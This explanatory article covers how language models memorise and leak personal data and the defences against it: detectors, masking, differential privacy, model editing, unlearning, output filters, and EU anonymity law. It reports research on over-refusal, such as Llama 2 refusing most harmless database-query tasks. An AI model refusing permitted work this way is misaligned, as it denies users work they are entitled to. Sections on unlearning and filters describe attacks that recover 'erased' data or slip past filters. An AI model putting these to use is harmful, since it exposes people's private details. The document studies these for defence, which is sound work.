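The privacy tests in developers' safety reports mostly measure how a model behaves rather than what data it has memorised. For GPT-5, OpenAI included a "personal-data" category in its tests of disallowed content, and grading models checked whether each answer was unsafe under the company's policies. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored slightly lower in this category than the older o3, a difference that OpenAI attributed to natural variation. A good score means that the model rarely gave unsafe answers in the test, but it doesn't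 show how many real phone numbers or addresses the weights contain, or how many an attacker could extract with a different prompt.

The table of contents in Anthropic's report on Opus 5 lists no tests of memorisation or of personal data leaking from the weights. One of the report's misuse tests is relevant to privacy. It gives a model that controls a computer 112 harmful tasks, some of which involve surveillance or collecting data without permission. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 refused 81.70%. Much of the improvement came from tasks that asked the model to compile information about private individuals or to produce fraudulent documents.

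This is a real gain for someone like Ines, because the newer model is more likely to refuse when a stalker asks it to search the web and build a profile of her. But the test measures whether the model will help gather data from elsewhere, so it doesn't show whether the model could recite her number from memory.

The published comparisons also lag behind the products. Deniz and colleagues tested the commercial models in their study in March and April 2026, and newer ones have since replaced most of them. None of the comparisons between generations described here includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. Their developers are best placed to compare them with earlier models, because they have the earlier versions, know what data each was trained on, and can switch off the filters. They could run the same extraction attack with equal effort on each version and publish the number of verified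 leaks with and without the filters.

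## Which defences remove personal data, and which only hide it?

A defence removes personal data if nobody could extract the data from the model even with full access to its weights. It only hides the data if they are still in the weights but harder to reach. Masking a person's phone number before training removes it, provided the masking software finds it. A filter that blocks the number in a chatbot's replies only hides it, because the weights are unchanged. Training methods that limit how much a model can learn from one record are harder to classify, as are edits to a model that has already learned too much.

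### Finding personal data before training

Developers depend on software to detect personal data in their training text. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model small enough to run on a laptop. It labels each token as background or as part of one of eight kinds of data: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, dates, web addresses, account numbers, and passwords or other secrets. It bases each label on the token and the 128 tokens on either side. A second step then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which makes the model less likely to label only part of a name. Other software can then replace each labelled item with a placeholder.

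Recall is the share of personal data that a detector finds, and precision is the share of flagged text that is personal data. The table gives Privacy Filter's token-level results from *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026).

| Test text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents in six European languages | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| Legal and medical questions | 79.5% | 41.4% |
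| Legal and medical questions, after fine-tuning on a tenth of the training examples | 96.0% | 96.3% |

Even a detector with the best of these recall figures misses a lot of data. If it has a 2% chance of missing each item, independently of the others, a document with 50 items has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of keeping at least one. Precision is low on legal and medical questions partly because the test labels only the details of the person asking and counts the detection of anyone else's as a false alarm.

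*GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) reports the same kind of test, run for a company with a competing detector. This test was stricter, counting an item as found only if the detector marked its exact beginning and end. Privacy Filter found 64.0% of the items in legal text and 67.1% in medical text. The company's own detector, the best in the comparison, found 72.2% and 68.1%, so it still missed more than a quarter of the items in each.

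How well Privacy Filter detects personal data depends on the surrounding words. In short English sentences, it found 91.9% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before the number, 57.4% when the phrase came after, and 31.8% when there was no such phrase. A contact list with a column of bare numbers would therefore be a hard case. Recall also varied by language, from 80.1% for Hausa to 93.1% for Portuguese on synthetic text in thirteen other languages.

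### Names that look like minerals

Detectors also miss some people's names more often than others. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), Pham, Kairouz and colleagues collected about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put each name into short passages that could be about a person or a thing. One passage mentions "traces of Adomite" at a work site and then a culprit who has left. Most models took Adomite, a surname, for a substance. The table shows the share of names that some of the detectors recognised as people.

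| Detector | Popular US first names | Ambiguous names, average | Mineral-like names |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 99.2% | 80% | 55% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.6% | 78% | 61% |
| Flair, an older specialised tool | 96.5% | 76% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97.1% | 68% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 57% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.2% | 47% | 3% |

The researchers chose both the names and the passages to be difficult, so the results are not error rates for ordinary documents. The 22 volunteers who took a survey recognised only about half of the ambiguous names as human names, and missed a fifth of the popular ones. Newer models have also replaced all of the language models in the table. The results still show that a detector's average can hide much weaker protection for people with unusual names. Ines Kovar may be one of them, since Kovar is also the name of an alloy.

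### What masking leaves behind

Even if the software finds every name and number, the rest of the record can still be distinctive. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning two open models on 5,000 synthetic patient records. They added 100 invented patients, each taking a medicine with a made-up name, and measured how predictable each medicine's name had become to the model.

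Privacy Filter masked the patients' names and addresses but left the medicines, which are outside its eight categories. Models fine-tuned on the masked records learned the medicines about as well as models trained on unmasked records. This leak is limited, because a model that never saw a patient's name can't have learned who takes the medicine. But a rare medicine can still identify a patient to anyone who knows the only person in town who takes it.

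The researchers got better results by having a language model rewrite each record and replace any detail rare enough to identify the patient with a plausible invented one. This leaked less than plain paraphrasing and usually produced a more capable model. Rewrites by GPT-5.5 protected the records better than rewrites by a 4-billion-parameter model, but models trained on the GPT-5.5 versions were less capable. The method doesn't mathematically guarantee privacy, and it depends on the rewriting model identifying which details are rare.

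Removing duplicates is another common step, because models reproduce frequently repeated items far more often than rare ones. It works best when whole documents are identical. If two emails have different messages but the same signature, software that compares entire documents keeps both copies of the phone number in that signature. Zhao and colleagues cite recent work showing that approximate copies also cause memorisation. Deduplication also keeps one copy on purpose, so it makes Ines's number harder to extract but doesn't remove it from the training data.

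### Limiting what one record can teach

Differential privacy doesn't require software to recognise personal data. It limits how much any single record, whatever it contains, can affect the finished model.

Take two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Training involves random choices, so each set could produce many different models. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

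P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The inequality also has to hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped. The guarantee covers anything anyone later does with the model, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. If both were zero, the record would make no difference, so the model could learn nothing from any record.

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is a model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained this way from the start, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose a model that had never seen Ines's ten-digit number would produce it by luck once in ten billion tries. If her number is in one protected record, the chance is at most

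e² × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which is still less than one in a billion.

To achieve this, developers change how the software adjusts the weights. At each step, it draws a random batch of records and calculates a gradient for each one separately. A gradient is a list of numbers that describes how to change the weights to reduce the model's error on that record. An odd record, such as one with a number the model couldn't predict, tends to have a long gradient. The software shortens any gradient *g* that is longer than a limit *C*:

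clipped *g* = *g* × min(1, *C* / length of *g*).

If *C* is 1 and the gradient for Ines's record has a length of 5, the software scales it down to a length of 1. A gradient with a length of 0.8 stays as it is. The software then adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise with a spread proportional to *C*. No record can contribute more than *C*, so the noise makes it hard to tell whether any particular record was in the batch. Patterns that many records share add up across the batch and remain visible above the noise. The software then updates the weights, and a separate calculation tracks how much ε the training has used, which is less with more noise or fewer steps.

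### One person in ten documents

The guarantee applies to whatever the developer counts as one record. For VaultGemma, that is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, somewhat less than two pages of text. It isn't a person. If Ines's number is in ten sequences, removing her from the training data means removing ten records, and the inequality has to be applied ten times in a row. For two records, the result is

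P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε (e^ε · P[*M*(*D*″) ∈ *S*] + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · P[*M*(*D*″) ∈ *S*] + (1 + e^ε) δ,

where *D*″ lacks both. For *k* records, the first factor becomes e^(*k*ε), and δ grows almost as fast. With VaultGemma's values and ten sequences, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The limit on the chance of producing Ines's number rises from less than one in a billion to about 5.7%. With twelve sequences, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

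This is a worst case, and actual leakage can be much lower. Zhao and colleagues trained models with an ε of 8 and repeated some invented patients 64 times in the training data. The formal guarantee gives those patients no meaningful protection, yet the models still predicted the names of their medicines poorly. Google tested VaultGemma by giving it the beginnings of training passages and found no detectable memorisation. Google also said that the model will generally be able to provide facts that appear in many sequences.

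A developer can apply the protection to people rather than single records by grouping each person's records and clipping their combined contribution. A hospital could group records by patient number, but a company that trains on web pages can't do this because it doesn't know which pages mention the same person.

Differentially private training lowers a model's quality. Google reported that VaultGemma, which was trained this way, performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Clipping and noise most reduce what a model learns from rare cases, and this learning is an important source of accuracy according to the 2019 theory of memorisation.

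In the patient-record experiment, differential privacy reduced leakage but left models less capable than most of the other methods did. Part of both effects may come from the larger batches used in private training, which held about 512 records, compared with 4 in ordinary fine-tuning. Over two passes through 7,340 records, private training made roughly 29 updates to the model and ordinary fine-tuning made 3,670. A model updated so few times would learn less about everything, even without the noise that differential privacy adds.

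### Editing a model that already leaks

Retraining a large model from scratch to remove one person is too expensive, so researchers have developed ways to edit the finished model. *Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) starts with items the model is known to leak and changes the weights so that a prompt that used to produce someone's email address produces a dummy one.

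A language model consists of a stack of layers, each of which adds a list of numbers to a running total. The final total determines the next token. The method first finds a new total that would make the dummy address the most likely continuation. It then estimates how much each layer contributed to the old total and gives each layer the same share of the new one. To make a layer produce its share, the software adds this correction to one of the layer's tables of weights:

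Δ = (*V** − *V*₀*) *K**ᵀ (*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ + *K***K**ᵀ)⁻¹.

*K** holds the signals that reach that table when the model processes the memorised prompts. *V*₀* is the layer's current output for those signals, and *V** is the output it should produce. *K*₀ holds signals from ordinary Wikipedia text, and including it in the last term keeps the correction small wherever it would affect ordinary text.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-J, using email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses from its training data. They prompted the model with the 50, 100 or 200 tokens that preceded each item. The paper reports 2,655 leaks before editing and 5 afterwards. Its detailed counts of leaks before editing add up to only 2,179. The difference of 476 equals the number of email addresses leaked with 100-token prompts, so the total probably counts these twice. The counts also include many items up to three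 times, once for each prompt length. Neither problem affects the main result, a fall of more than 99%. Prompts containing only a person's name or similar identifier produced 114 leaks before editing and none afterwards.

The edited model performed almost as well as before on standard tests, and the same prompts produced no correct new items. That compares well with retraining after a deletion, which can expose other people's data. But to make the edit, the developer needs the training text and must know which items leak. Ruzzetti and colleagues left attacks that use many queries per item to future work. An attacker with the weights might also recover more, so the results show that the edit blocks the tested attacks, but not that it erases the data.

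### An item can be too well forgotten

Unlearning methods usually train the model further on the data it should forget. The simplest one reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the correct answer less likely. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that this can leave a very clear trace.

Researchers invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number, and trained a model to memorise these details. They then tested five existing methods for making the model unlearn some of the data. After one of these, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but it ranked the correct characters at the very bottom of its predictions. An auditor could recover up to 97% of the postcodes by always picking the least likely letter or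 digit. This ranking revealed the postcodes because a model that had never seen them would not be expected to rank their characters last.

The audit requires the model's full predictions, so anyone who downloads the weights could run it, but a chatbot user couldn't. Hu and colleagues also found that rounding a model's weights to save memory recovered little of the personal data, though in earlier work it had brought back unlearned general knowledge.

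Another weakness of unlearning is that questions combining several facts often recovered more than simple questions did, as *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports. A method described in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore also unlearns the facts from which a model could work out the target. This again matters much more for Ines's city, which a model might infer from her choir and her employer, than for her phone number, which doesn't follow from anything else about her.

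### A recovery rate of 84.3%

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested four unlearning methods on a small Llama model trained on facts about 200 invented authors. The researchers used each method to make the model forget two of the authors. On a standard measure, three of the resulting models were almost indistinguishable from one that had never been trained on those two. The researchers then had a second language model write and refine prompts of eight kinds for each of 40 questions. These attacks succeeded in 72.8% to 84.3% of tests, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% without any unlearning.

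These facts were not personal data, because the authors are fictional, though some, such as a place of birth, would be if the authors were real. None of the results concerns a real person's contact details, and a biography is easier to guess than a phone number. In the paper's main example, the attack recovered the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which was Kuwait City. A model with no training data about him might well have guessed the same answer from his name.

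The evaluation lacks a comparison with the same attack on a model that was never trained on the two authors. If the attack also "recovered" half of the answers from that model, much of the 84.3% would be guessing. The scoring was also lenient, since a judge model rated how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a success. A person checked the judge's verdicts on ten replies and found seven correct. Two of the three errors were wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks.

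Plain questions in seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of tests, but the researchers measured leaks by word overlap with the correct answer. This method may miss correct answers written in a different script, which might explain why the rate was zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

The study is good evidence that a high score on a standard unlearning test doesn't show that the information is gone, but weaker evidence of how much remained. A third study, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), supports the idea that unlearning often hides information. Researchers recovered some of the forgotten facts by adjusting an unlearned model's internal activity, without training it on them again, so unlearning had not erased those facts.

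### Filters on what comes out

The last place to stop a leak is the output. The simplest filter compares each reply with a list of protected strings and blocks any match. The company has to keep the list, which is itself a collection of personal data unless the company scrambles it.

Exact matching misses reformatted details, as the SSP-Bench results showed. Software can strip punctuation before comparing text, but it can't easily anticipate every format. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2023 study showing that training data can remain recoverable even when a filter prevents exact copies.

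A detector such as Privacy Filter needs no list, because it looks for anything that resembles personal data. When de Bourcy and colleagues tested it on altered formats, it found 97.6% of items with words in place of the dots and @ sign, but only 67.4% of those with spelled-out digits and 63.1% of those with unusual spacing. Each test had only 85 to 270 examples.

Paraphrase is harder to stop. "She has had asthma since childhood" and "her breathing problems began at primary school" reveal much the same thing but share almost no words. Translation causes the same problem for a diagnosis or an occupation, but email addresses and phone numbers usually look the same in any language. An output filter could therefore catch an email address extracted with a translated prompt that an English-only prompt filter would miss.

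### The cost to people with a right to the data

A filter that blocks every phone number would keep Ines's number from both a stranger and the letting agent. Refusals have the same drawback, which safe rates don't measure.

*Text-to-Refused-SQL* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models refuse a common office task, turning a question in plain English into a database query. Someone at a clinic might ask for the email addresses of patients who missed an appointment. Writing the query reveals nothing, since the database checks the user's permissions when the query runs, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake. They used 319 health databases with invented personal details and 15 questions for each.

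Llama 2 refused up to 97% of questions when the system prompt instructed it to be safe and ethical. It refused 58% of questions that asked for no personal data, apparently because the database contained columns of personal data. Its average refusal rate fell from 78% to 6% when it was instructed only to be helpful. Llama 3 refused at most 18% of questions and Llama 3.1 at most 9%. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Phi-4 refused fewer than 1%.

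These rates overstate how often a user would see a refusal. The researchers asked each question five times and counted it as refused if any answer was a refusal. If refusals were independent, a model that refused 2% of the time would score 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. All the models are also old. Still, the fall from Llama 2 to its successors suggests that the worst over-refusal was a flaw in early safety training that developers could correct.

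A low refusal rate doesn't prove that a model has good judgement. A model that writes every query it is asked for will also write one for a contractor who shouldn't see the patients' addresses, which is a serious problem unless the database enforces permissions.

A more selective approach is to mask only the details a task doesn't need, before sending the text to a model. To summarise Ines's rental history, for example, an assistant needs the dates but not her phone number. *PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,842 examples. Current models found personal data adequately but had much more trouble deciding which details a request required, especially when a text mentioned several people.

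### When does the law treat a model as anonymous?

European data protection law applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. If a model's weights count as personal data, Ines may be able to demand that the company erase her data from them. If the weights are anonymous, she can't, though she still has rights over the training data and what a chatbot says about her.

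The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators have to assess each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that somebody could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

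Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model stores no personal data because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them. On this view, holding or sharing a model isn't processing personal data, and people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs.

Hamburg describes the mechanism correctly, but the Enron experiments showed that models can still reproduce real contact details. The Board's test fits that evidence better because it depends on what people can extract. Hamburg's view still has some merit for the many people whose details appear only once or twice, because models rarely reproduce such details.

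Under the Board's test, a defence that only hides data can still count. If a company keeps the weights secret and its filters withstand realistic attacks, the likelihood of extraction through queries may be insignificant. If the company then publishes the weights, the filters no longer protect the data and anyone can use methods like the one that recovered the postcodes, so the same model could fail the test. The Board also expects developers to document the steps they took to limit personal data in training and the results of attack tests, among other things. A developer who can't supply this documentation may breach the law's accountability rules.

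In June 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announced PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), a project to build a software library that companies and regulators could use to test whether a model leaks personal data. The CNIL said existing methods were scattered across academic papers and hard for companies to use. It planned to develop the library over 18 months with the French cybersecurity agency, a government centre of expertise in digital regulation, and a publicly funded research programme on privacy. At least part of the library would be open source.

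A shared library would make results from different companies easier to compare, particularly if it standardised the attacks and the query budget. But the Board gave no number for "insignificant", so a regulator who measured one verified leak in a million queries would still have to decide whether that was low enough.
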